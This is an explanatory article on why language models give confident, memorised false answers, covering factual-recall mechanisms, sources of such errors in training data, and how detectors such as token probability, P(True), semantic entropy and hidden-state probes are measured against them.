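# Why false answers that a language model has memorised are hard to detect and correct

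## How a language model recalls facts, and the kinds of wrong answer it gives

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people now use such programs to answer factual questions. Many of the false answers they give are guesses, which change when someone asks again, perhaps to a different city or year. Others stay the same. A memorised false answer is a wrong answer that training has strongly associated with the subject of the question, so the model gives it fluently, confidently and repeatedly. It is hard to detect because it looks exactly like correct recall to someone who sees only the output. It can also remain after attempts to correct it.

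### The basic vocabulary

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during pretraining. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that this text contains trillions of tokens from the web, including much fabricated and outdated material. Pretraining rewards the model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Parametric knowledge is what the model can then answer from its weights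 alone. Context is the text supplied with the question, such as a retrieved document, and does not change the weights.

Sampling temperature controls how the program chooses each token from the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "Barack Obama was born in the city of" a model gives Chicago a probability of 0.6, Honolulu 0.3 and some third city 0.1 (treating each name as one token). At temperature 1 the program samples from those probabilities. At temperature *T* it first raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to sum to 1. At 0.5 it therefore squares them, and Chicago rises to 0.78 while Honolulu falls to 0.20. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which produces the greedy answer. A low temperature therefore makes a model look more certain than its original probabilities imply.

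False output is usually called hallucination, which is a broad term. The survey separates text that departs from the user's input, text that contradicts what the model wrote earlier, and text that conflicts with established facts or that nobody can verify. The third kind, fact-conflicting hallucination, includes both memorised false answers and the guesses that people confuse them with.

### Three steps from subject to answer

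Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a representation of each token, which is a long list of numbers, and revises it layer by layer. Each layer adds two updates to the representation, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from an MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network), which processes each token separately.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how these updates produce a fact by disabling parts of the computation and measuring how much worse the model's answers became. They used two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 queries for each, and kept only queries that the model completed correctly. An example of this type of query is "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", with the answer Chicago.

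First, the early layers add information related to the subject to the representation at its last token, "Obama". When Geva and colleagues projected such representations back on to the vocabulary, the top words for Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". By the middle and upper layers, close to half of the fifty top-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of this information comes from the MLP sublayers. Switching off the early ones cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%.

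Next, attention carries information to the last token of the prompt, "of", where the model makes its prediction. Information about the relation ("taught law in the city of") arrives first, and information about the subject follows in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking the transfer of subject information in those layers lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%.

Finally, the upper layers extract the attribute that matches the relation. In the subject's representation, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average among all tokens, and the attention update moved it to first. Geva and colleagues observed this in 68% of GPT-2's queries, so the other 32% of answers were produced either in some other way or by an extraction that their method missed.

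*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats this outline as canonical, with the refinement that the contributions of several mechanisms add up. Models differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models but found that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations in attention.

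The same recall process can produce an error when the prompt is changed to "Barack Obama was born in the city of". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Obama's link with Chicago to show how a model may answer Chicago here too, although he was born in Honolulu. Because a token can draw only on the tokens before it, the representation at "Obama" is identical in both prompts, and Chicago is rightly prominent in it. The error comes later, when the model processes "born in" but still doesn't rank Honolulu above Chicago. No signal confined to the subject's tokens could therefore distinguish the correct answer to the earlier prompt from the wrong answer to this one, so any trace of the mistake must be in later tokens.

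Guessing works differently. In Cheang and colleagues' example, a model given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" may produce "Portland" even though it has stored nothing about any such person. Enrichment adds little information for attention to carry, so the answer depends mostly on the wording of the prompt, and the probability spreads over many candidate cities.

Language models guess because pretraining requires them to predict a next token whether or not they have stored the relevant fact, so later training has to teach them to decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines by default, but a signal for "known entities", such as Michael Jordan, suppresses that default. Asked about an unknown "Michael Batkin", the model declined until the researchers switched on the "known answer" signal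 by hand, and it then answered that Batkin plays chess. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had earlier found similar recognition signals, which could also make a model refuse questions about people it recognises. These signals register whether a name is familiar. Obama's name is familiar whatever the question, so the default is also suppressed when the model is asked for his birthplace, whether or not it retrieves the right city.

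### Four ways of being wrong

Some wrong answers are accurate recall of false text in the training data. For years, websites repeated the false claim that Obama was born in Kenya. A model trained on enough copies of that claim and too few corrections would answer "Kenya" even though all three steps of recall worked normally.

The answer "Chicago" may come from training text that is entirely true. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that models merge facts into false statements even when the training text contains only true ones, because a common pattern overrides a rarer condition in the question. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) then found that the rate of such errors rises with the logarithm of the dominant fact's relative popularity and with the logarithm of model size. An example in the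 *Siren's Song* survey seems to be the same kind of error. When asked who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was, a model answered Urraca of Castile, who was his wife.

A model can also fail to give a right answer that it has stored. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered Arctic fox when the prompt also told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures how common such failures are. It counts a fact as encoded if the model could supply it inside its original Wikipedia passage, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to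 33% of them without first writing out their reasoning. Across the models tested, such reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

The two groups define "stored" differently. Simhi and colleagues ask a question six times and treat six misses as a sign that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues would often find the same fact by restoring the passage it came from. Their test counts many apparent gaps in knowledge as failures of recall, so the number of errors made "despite knowledge" depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers look for the knowledge.

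The last kind of wrong answer is a guess made without knowledge, such as Portland for Brenda Johnston. Some of these guesses still draw on something the model has learned. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes models trained on invented people whose surnames were correlated with some attribute, at a strength that could be adjusted. When the correlation was strong, the models tended to apply it to people who had never appeared in training. These answers were guesses about the person based on a learned association with the name, and they were harder to detect than guesses without one.

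Memorised false answers come mainly from false text in the training data and from misapplied associations. An error can also be of more than one kind. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace has very probably also stored the correct answer, Honolulu, in which case the error is both a misapplied association and a failure of recall.

### Four labels for overlapping sets of errors

Researchers usually sort errors by what they can measure rather than by cause, because the cause is hard to observe. Each group has coined its own term.

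Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model repeats it, whatever the cause. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, classify errors by confidence, which they measure in three ways: the probability of the answer, the agreement among repeated samples, and the model's stated confidence. Cheang and colleagues block attention from the subject's tokens and measure how much the output probabilities change. A large change indicates an associated hallucination, a wrong answer driven by a strong learned link to the subject, and a small change indicates an unassociated hallucination. *HACK* uses the term "certainty misalignment" for a confident error on a question that the model can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) had earlier called the same pattern CHOKE in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*.

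| Label | A wrong answer qualifies if | Must the right answer be stored? | Causes it can include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent error | the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning | No | All four |
| Delusion | confidence in it exceeds the average for correct answers | No | All four |
| Associated hallucination | cutting attention from the subject shifts the output more than it does for the average correct answer | No | False text, misapplied association, failed recall; a guess only if the name itself carries a learned link |
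| Certainty misalignment | the model answers correctly in six out of six direct attempts, then wrongly and with high certainty under another prompt | Yes | Failed recall, often with a misapplied association |

"Obama was born in Chicago" could fit all four labels at once, but "Kenya", from a model that had absorbed only the false claim, could fit only the first three. *HACK* deliberately excludes errors that stem from wrong or missing knowledge. It calls a confident error an "uninformed guess" when the model lacks the right answer, and the term covers both memorised falsehoods and confident inventions. Findings about certainty misalignment therefore concern a related kind of error, and they carry over to memorised false answers only where the model can also produce the right answer.

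The other labels are imprecise too. Suppose a model gives Chicago 82% and the correct answer, Honolulu, 18% at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares and rescales these probabilities, which raises Chicago to about 95%, and the chance that fifteen samples in a row all name it is then about one half. So an error can count as self-consistent even when the correct answer has almost a fifth of the probability at temperature 1, and whether it does may depend on chance. The label "delusion" depends even more on the method of measurement. Xu and colleagues classed between 21% and 78% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors on a set of trivia questions as delusions, depending on how they measured confidence.

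### How to score a detector

A detector gives each answer a suspicion score. The standard measure of its quality is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Suppose a detector has scored five answers. Two are right, with scores of 0.5 and 0.1. Three are wrong: the guess about Brenda Johnston at 0.9, a guess about another stranger at 0.6, and "Obama was born in Chicago" at 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of them, failing only where 0.2 meets 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

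That respectable score combines two very different results. On the guesses alone, the detector ranks all four pairs correctly and scores 1. On the Obama error alone, it ranks one of two pairs correctly and scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The same split appears in real tests. Cheang and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell a Llama model's wrong answers from its right ones. It scored 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones. A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends partly on how many memorised errors are in the test set. A score falls below 0.5 when a detector tends to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones.

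## How false answers get into a model's memory

A language model that learns to continue human text also learns to continue the false parts of it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is highly probable given the training text, and presents 817 questions written to provoke such answers. When GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, was asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, a false claim that many people believe and many have written down.

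Some false answers arise because the model has not learned a skill, rather than because it has copied a widespread mistake. GPT-3 also gave the product of 1241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643, because it had not learned to multiply. A bigger model fits its training text more closely, so it should make fewer mistakes of this sort but repeat popular misconceptions more often, since the text contains them.

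### Bigger models once repeated more misconceptions

To build the test, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently got right. They kept 437 and added another 380 without trying them on the model. The largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged accuracy, performed best of the models tested and avoided false statements on 58% of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94%. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

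As the mirror example also shows, the scoring counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so small models could score well by saying very little. The filtering also biased the test against the largest GPT-3 model. Neither problem seems to explain the whole trend. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give empty answers. The GPT-Neo/J family, which wasn't used in the filtering, followed the same pattern, and its largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

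The trend has since ended. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably close to human level. They attribute this partly to post-training, the further training that developers apply after pretraining, some of which targets truthfulness. Models without post-training also seem to improve with size now, though they score well below chat models of similar general ability.

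Scores are hard to compare because the test exists in several versions. *HalluLens* (2025) gives 60% for GPT-4 on the original multiple-choice version and notes that some reference answers are wrong or outdated. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that an automated judge rated as truthful 70% of the written answers from DeepSeek-R1 8B, a fairly small model.

The wording of the multiple-choice options also gives away some of the answers, which is a problem for the scores. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version with the question hidden. Evans and his co-authors therefore released a version with two options per question, although they found little sign that models had been exploiting the flaw. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that the new version has the same flaw. A classifier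 using six surface features, mainly the number of negations, sorted true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without seeing any question. Some of that accuracy reflects a legitimate pattern, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens.

Even a real improvement on TruthfulQA would show only that models handle well-known misconceptions better. The questions are public, and Evans and colleagues point out that developers may target them, or questions like them, in post-training. Developers don't target false claims that none of them has thought to test.

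### How many errors are confident

Ordinary trivia questions give a broader picture because nobody selected them to trick a model. Xu and colleagues used two sets of such questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On each set, they counted a model's delusions, meaning wrong answers in which its confidence was higher than its mean confidence on correct answers.

The table gives the share of each model's TriviaQA errors that exceeded the threshold. Token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Agreement is the percentage of repeated samples that match the most common answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Stated confidence is the percentage the model writes next to its answer.

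| Model | Wrong answers, % of all questions | Confident errors by token probability, % of errors | By agreement | By P(True) | By stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 25.5 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 77.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 48.6 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7 | 23.4 | 41.9 | 71.9 | 29.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 42.5 | 91.8 |

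The larger models made fewer errors, but on every measure except stated confidence, a greater share of their errors were confident. For the Llama models, errors above the threshold on the agreement measure made up 5.8% of all the 8B model's answers and 9.2% of the 70B model's, even though the 70B model made fewer errors overall. The two Llamas also come from different releases, so size may not be the only cause. On Natural Questions, between 24% and 38% of errors exceeded the threshold by token probability.

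These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is the mean confidence for correct answers, some errors will almost certainly exceed it unless confidence separates right answers from wrong ones nearly perfectly. Suppose a model states 100% confidence for nine answers in ten and 50% for the tenth, whether or not they are right. The mean is 95%, so 90% of its errors count as delusions. Mistral's 91.8% probably arises in a similar way, which makes it a better measure of how uninformative the model's stated confidence is than of how firmly it has memorised its errors.

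The estimate also depends on the scale used. When Xu and colleagues replaced each score with its rank among all answers, the P(True) figure for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 78% to 31%. Averaging several measures gives a somewhat more robust estimate, because an error must then score high on more than one of them to count. When token probability, agreement and P(True) were averaged, between 17% and 44% of errors still exceeded the threshold, depending on the model.

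The table includes only open models from 2023 and 2024. Xu and colleagues also scored one closed model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and 28.7% of its TriviaQA errors exceeded the threshold. The questions have answers of a few words, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in longer tasks.

### What happens when the model is asked to reconsider

Xu and colleagues next showed each model its own answer and told it to look for mistakes and to reply "I insist" only if it found nothing to improve. The models insisted on confident errors significantly more often than on other errors. This is partly expected, because a prompt to reconsider an answer resembles the P(True) question, and a model that assigns a high probability to "True" will tend to insist. The result still shows that a model's second assessment of an answer largely repeats its first.

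Letting Llama-3.1-8B decline to answer also had less effect on its confident errors than on its other errors. With a prompt that told it to say "I don't know" if it lacked the information, the model declined 4% of the TriviaQA questions on which it had made confident errors and 19% of those on which it had made other errors. Xu and colleagues tried six prompts, and the one that drew the most refusals raised these figures to 40% and 70%.

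They also tried training the models to decline. They took 10,000 TriviaQA questions, replaced the model's wrong answers with "I don't know", and varied the share of these examples in the training data. With 10% refusals in the data, Llama-3.1-8B declined 22% of the questions behind its confident errors and 44% of those behind its other errors. With 50%, those shares rose to 73% and 91%. Training can therefore make the model decline most of the questions behind its confident errors, but it also made the model decline many questions it had originally answered correctly. With 50% refusals, it declined 57% of all the test questions, about twice the share it had originally answered wrongly. The Qwen and Mistral models showed the same gap between confident errors and other errors.

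### Why agreement in the data produces confidence

Xu and colleagues investigated where confident errors come from by fine-tuning a model on questions about invented entities, whose answers no model could already know. They used the questions in the ALCUNA dataset that have numeric or multiple-choice answers. They corrupted correct answers by adding, deleting or changing characters, then mixed them with correct ones, varying the proportion of corrupted answers from 0% to 100%. They also varied how far the corrupted answers to a question agreed with each other: in one condition all of them were identical, and in another only a quarter were.

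As the proportion of false data grew, confident errors became more common and accuracy fell. Both changes were faster when the false answers agreed with each other than when they were scattered. In some conditions with scattered answers, confident errors declined.

The way models train explains why. Suppose a question appears many times in the training data, and a fraction *q*(*a*) of the copies give the answer *a*. If the model assigns that answer the probability *p*(*a*), its average training loss on the question is

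−Σ *q*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

and this is smallest when *p*(*a*) equals *q*(*a*) for every answer. The best the model can do is reproduce the frequencies in its data. Truth appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose the training data contains twenty copies of a question, eight with the right answer and twelve with a wrong one. If the twelve wrong copies agree, a model that matches these frequencies gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4, so its greedy answer is false. If the twelve are all different, each wrong answer gets 0.05 and the right answer still gets 0.4, so the greedy answer is correct even though most of the copies are false. Sampling at temperature 0.5 makes the model look more certain in both cases. It gives the wrong answer 69% of the time when the wrong copies agree, and the right answer 84% of the time when they all differ.

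A single copy of an answer usually changes a model's weights only a little, but each further copy moves the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on entirely correct answers, further passes through the data raised its accuracy and reduced its confident errors. Repetition strengthens a false answer in the same way when the copies agree on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) reports that three open models trained on 128 false statements per fact went on to assert some of those falsehoods, while controls trained on true statements asserted none.

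Real models don't match frequencies exactly, because what they learn from one question affects their answers to others. That could favour the truth, since true answers tend to be consistent with one another, unlike careless mistakes. Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one produced by an error generator. Krestnikov then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every false one the generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

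With random errors, the largest of these models (86 million weights) gave the correct solution 59%, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. So training filtered out some of the random errors but none of the consistent ones, except with one differently constructed false rule, against which the correct solution got about 56%.

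These models are roughly a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case, because a model can learn the rules that correct solutions follow. No rule predicts where a given person was born, so for isolated facts like that, the frequency of each answer in the training text probably matters even more.

### Confident errors from correct data

Xu and colleagues also found confident errors when they trained a model only on correct answers. Of 30,271 questions about invented entities, it got 6.8% wrong, and 206 of its wrong answers, or 0.7% of all its answers, were above the confidence threshold. Each of these had, on average, 27 other training items with similar questions and identical answers. The model probably blended neighbouring facts. If dozens of invented animals have the same lifespan, a model may give that lifespan to a similar animal that has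 a different one. The overshadowing errors described earlier, where a common pattern overrides a rarer condition, and the answers that models infer from surnames arise in much the same way.

Xu and colleagues then removed the similar items and trained again. Accuracy rose from 93.2% to 96.2%, and confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers.

The drop is consistent with interference between neighbouring facts, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The filter removed near-duplicate questions and every item that shared an answer with one of the 206 errors, which cut the data by more than a fifth, to 23,507 items. Taken literally, these rules would also remove the 206 questions themselves. If Xu and colleagues scored the new model without those questions, part of the improvement was automatic. Removing the same number of items at random would have been a useful comparison.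 There were also few confident errors to begin with, and fine-tuning on invented entities is much simpler than pretraining on the web.

### Answers that used to be true

A model can also learn an answer that was correct when people wrote its training text but later became false. The old answer may appear thousands of times in that text. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied such errors with 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. They took the date of each change from Wikidata, a public database, and compared it with each model's cutoff, the date its training data ended.

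Some of the wrong answers were correct at the training cutoff. Llama-2-7B, whose cutoff was September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the office. Newer training data would probably fix that error. Other answers were already out of date at the cutoff. The same model named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left before September 2022. It also named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when Sharp owned the company.

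The model may have given the Dynabook answer because older text about Toshiba's laptops heavily outnumbered newer text about Sharp. The older text had built up over many years and did not disappear when the company changed hands. A later training cutoff helps only if enough new text has appeared to outweigh the old, or if the model has learned to connect each answer with its dates. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested 18 models on that ability and found shortcomings even in large ones.

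Models also give many outdated answers with high confidence. Elbadry and colleagues measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few options. They looked at answers naming someone whose term had ended before the cutoff, on questions where the correct answer had changed again since. Of these, 31% had lower entropy than the median correct answer, which means the models were more confident in them. The figure would have been 50% if the models had been as confident in outdated answers as in correct ones, so their confidence in outdated answers was somewhat lower overall. The six models had at most 9 billion weights, and the questions covered only roles and ownership, which change hands often.

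## The view that a model's own signals reveal its errors

Many researchers hold that a language model contains usable signs of its own mistakes, even when its text shows none. One reason is that pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, so the model should strongly favour one answer where that text is consistent and spread its probability across several answers where the text contains nothing on the question. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) give another reason in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*. They argue that a model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to call this a misconception next, whereas after the true version it is more likely to turn to other planets. To predict the next words well, the model needs some internal record of whether the last sentence was true.

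The argument from frequencies applies better to a model's guesses than to falsehoods repeated in its training text. Azaria and Mitchell's argument could apply to both, if some of the training text corrects the falsehood.

### Token probability

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. The model chooses each token given the question *q* and the tokens before it, so the probability of an answer *a* with *n* tokens is the product

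P(*a* | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁).

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a long answer can score low even when the model was confident at every step. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, while ten tokens at 0.9 each give only 0.35. Researchers therefore often take the geometric mean, which is 0.85 for the short answer and 0.9 for the long one.

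Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, measured this signal in a late version of GPT-3 on two sets of about 1,000 questions. Correct answers had an average probability equivalent to 0.88 per token on both sets, while wrong answers averaged 0.76 on one and 0.80 on the other. Wrong answers were less probable on average, as expected, but a typical one still had a high probability.

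The probabilities are more informative when the format removes irrelevant choices, such as wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of each option's letter. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was well calibrated, meaning options it rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. This held even on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. Further training on human feedback seemed to ruin the calibration, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored it, so the training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence, which remained informative.

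Free-form answers lack this advantage. A model splits the probability of a single answer between different wordings, such as "Honolulu" and "He was born in Honolulu". Azaria and Mitchell add that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are, so a true sentence with a rare name can have a lower probability than a false one made of common words.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

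P(True) avoids the problem of wording by asking the model whether its own answer is true or false. The model first answers the original question. A second prompt repeats that question, shows the answer as a "Proposed Answer", offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends with "The proposed answer is:". The score is the probability the model gives to (A).

Kadavath and colleagues had models rate the probability that their own answers were correct, using trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and code. Answers that the 52-billion-weight model rated above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, the ratings tended to be near 0.5 and were poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of right answers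 above wrong ones.

Showing the model several of its own attempts helped more on short answers. In the paper's example, the prompt asks who the third president of the United States was, lists five "brainstormed ideas" in which Thomas Jefferson appears twice, and asks whether James Monroe is correct. Because the list shows how much the model's answers vary, this version of P(True) partly measures agreement among them.

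Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, labelled each one right or wrong, and trained the model with an added output to predict the share that were right. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". On new trivia questions it reached an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on story completion. The story completion score rose to 0.85 once the training data included that task.

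Such a predictor might learn only which questions are hard in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were pretrained on different data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that it had learned something about its own abilities as well as the general difficulty of the questions.

### Semantic entropy

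Repeated sampling gives a direct view of how widely a model's answers vary, but the count must ignore differences of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do this in three steps. They sample several answers at temperature 1, ten in their main tests. They then group the answers by meaning, putting two together if another language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, they compute the entropy over the groups:

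SE(*x*) = −Σ P(*c* | *x*) ln P(*c* | *x*),

where *x* is the question, *c* runs over the groups, and P(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of the answers in a group, rescaled so that the groups sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are hidden, the share of samples in each group serves almost as well.

Suppose that a model is asked ten times where Brenda Johnston was born, and replies Portland five times, Denver three times and Boston twice. The entropy is

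−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten different cities would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If the model names Honolulu ten times as Obama's birthplace, the entropy is 0, however differently it words the ten replies. If it names Chicago ten times, the entropy is also 0.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five question sets with six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for P(True) with brainstormed answers, and 0.687 for a simple probe. Some of the method's mistakes came from the grouping. When Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date of a launch and sometimes only the year, the method counted these as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

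A related method needs only one extra prompt. Joo and colleagues asked GPT-3 each question again, but started its answer for it with an opening such as "I am not sure but it could be". Across four such openings and two question sets, the model repeated 83 to 90% of its correct answers and 33 to 48% of its wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only "confabulations", which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would change them. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. They exclude answers that are consistently wrong because of errors in the training data, such as common misconceptions, as well as lies told in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. The first exclusion covers memorised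 false answers that come from false text, and the last arguably covers those that come from misapplied associations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not present low semantic entropy as evidence that an answer is true.

They do argue that the excluded errors are a minority. A probe can in principle learn to spot errors of any kind, but theirs detected errors less accurately than semantic entropy did, which suggests to them that confabulations were the main kind of error. This inference depends on the quality of the probe, a logistic regression on the model's final layer trained on 400 questions per dataset, and researchers have since built much better probes.

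### Probes on hidden states

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many statements or questions whose correct labels they know, record its activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output) at some layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels. Applying the classifier to activations from new text then takes very little computation.

Azaria and Mitchell built 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly from tables of facts, swapping entries to make false sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network, called a probe, on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the facts of one subject. The best probe averaged 71% accuracy with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained in the same way on the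 output of BERT, a much smaller language model, scored 54%, so surface wording explains little of the result. OPT-6.7B also scored about 54% when it was given labelled examples and asked directly. Its activations therefore contained information about truth that it could not express in its answers.

The best OPT probe read the 20th of 32 layers, while a probe of the last layer averaged only 64%. This is probably because the last layers mostly prepare the next token and discard information not needed for that task.

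The swapped sentences are easier to detect as false than a model's own mistakes. A model that has stored hydrogen's atomic number is unlikely to write 34, whereas an error it makes itself must have been a plausible output for it. Azaria and Mitchell also report good results on sentences that a language model generated, half of them false. Critics object that such a probe may detect how strongly a model recalls something rather than whether it is true, as the next section discusses.

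How well a probe works also depends on the data it was trained on. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions, but fail between very different ones, and concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in two small models. For science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, the directions in activation space that best separated right from wrong answers were nearly at right angles to one another.

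On factual questions, recent probes perform very well. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the middle layers of three models, using GPT-4o to label each answer as right or wrong. The network can read the question and answer together, or the question alone, which allows a warning before the model has written anything. The table gives AUROC scores for Qwen-2.5-7B, including the better of two versions of HaloScope, an earlier detector that also reads middle layers.

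| Question set | Semantic entropy | HaloScope | DRIFT, question only | DRIFT, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| NQ-Open | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| WebQuestions | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

DRIFT had the best score in 10 of 12 settings across the three models. The exceptions were Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro, where they answered so few questions correctly that the probe had few correct answers to learn from. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained on one question set and tested on another, with the layer fixed in advance, the version that read the answers still scored between 0.75 and 0.93.

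The main results may somewhat overstate how well the probes work, because they use the best-performing layer in each setting. The labels may also count some wrong answers as correct. Bhatnagar and colleagues put Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA at 85.7%, whereas Xu and colleagues, in the study of delusions described earlier, found that a model of the same name and size answered only about 60% correctly. Even so, the gap over semantic entropy is too large for Farquhar and colleagues' inference to hold. A good probe detects many errors that semantic entropy misses, and some of those may well be errors that the model repeats, though the average score can't show how many.

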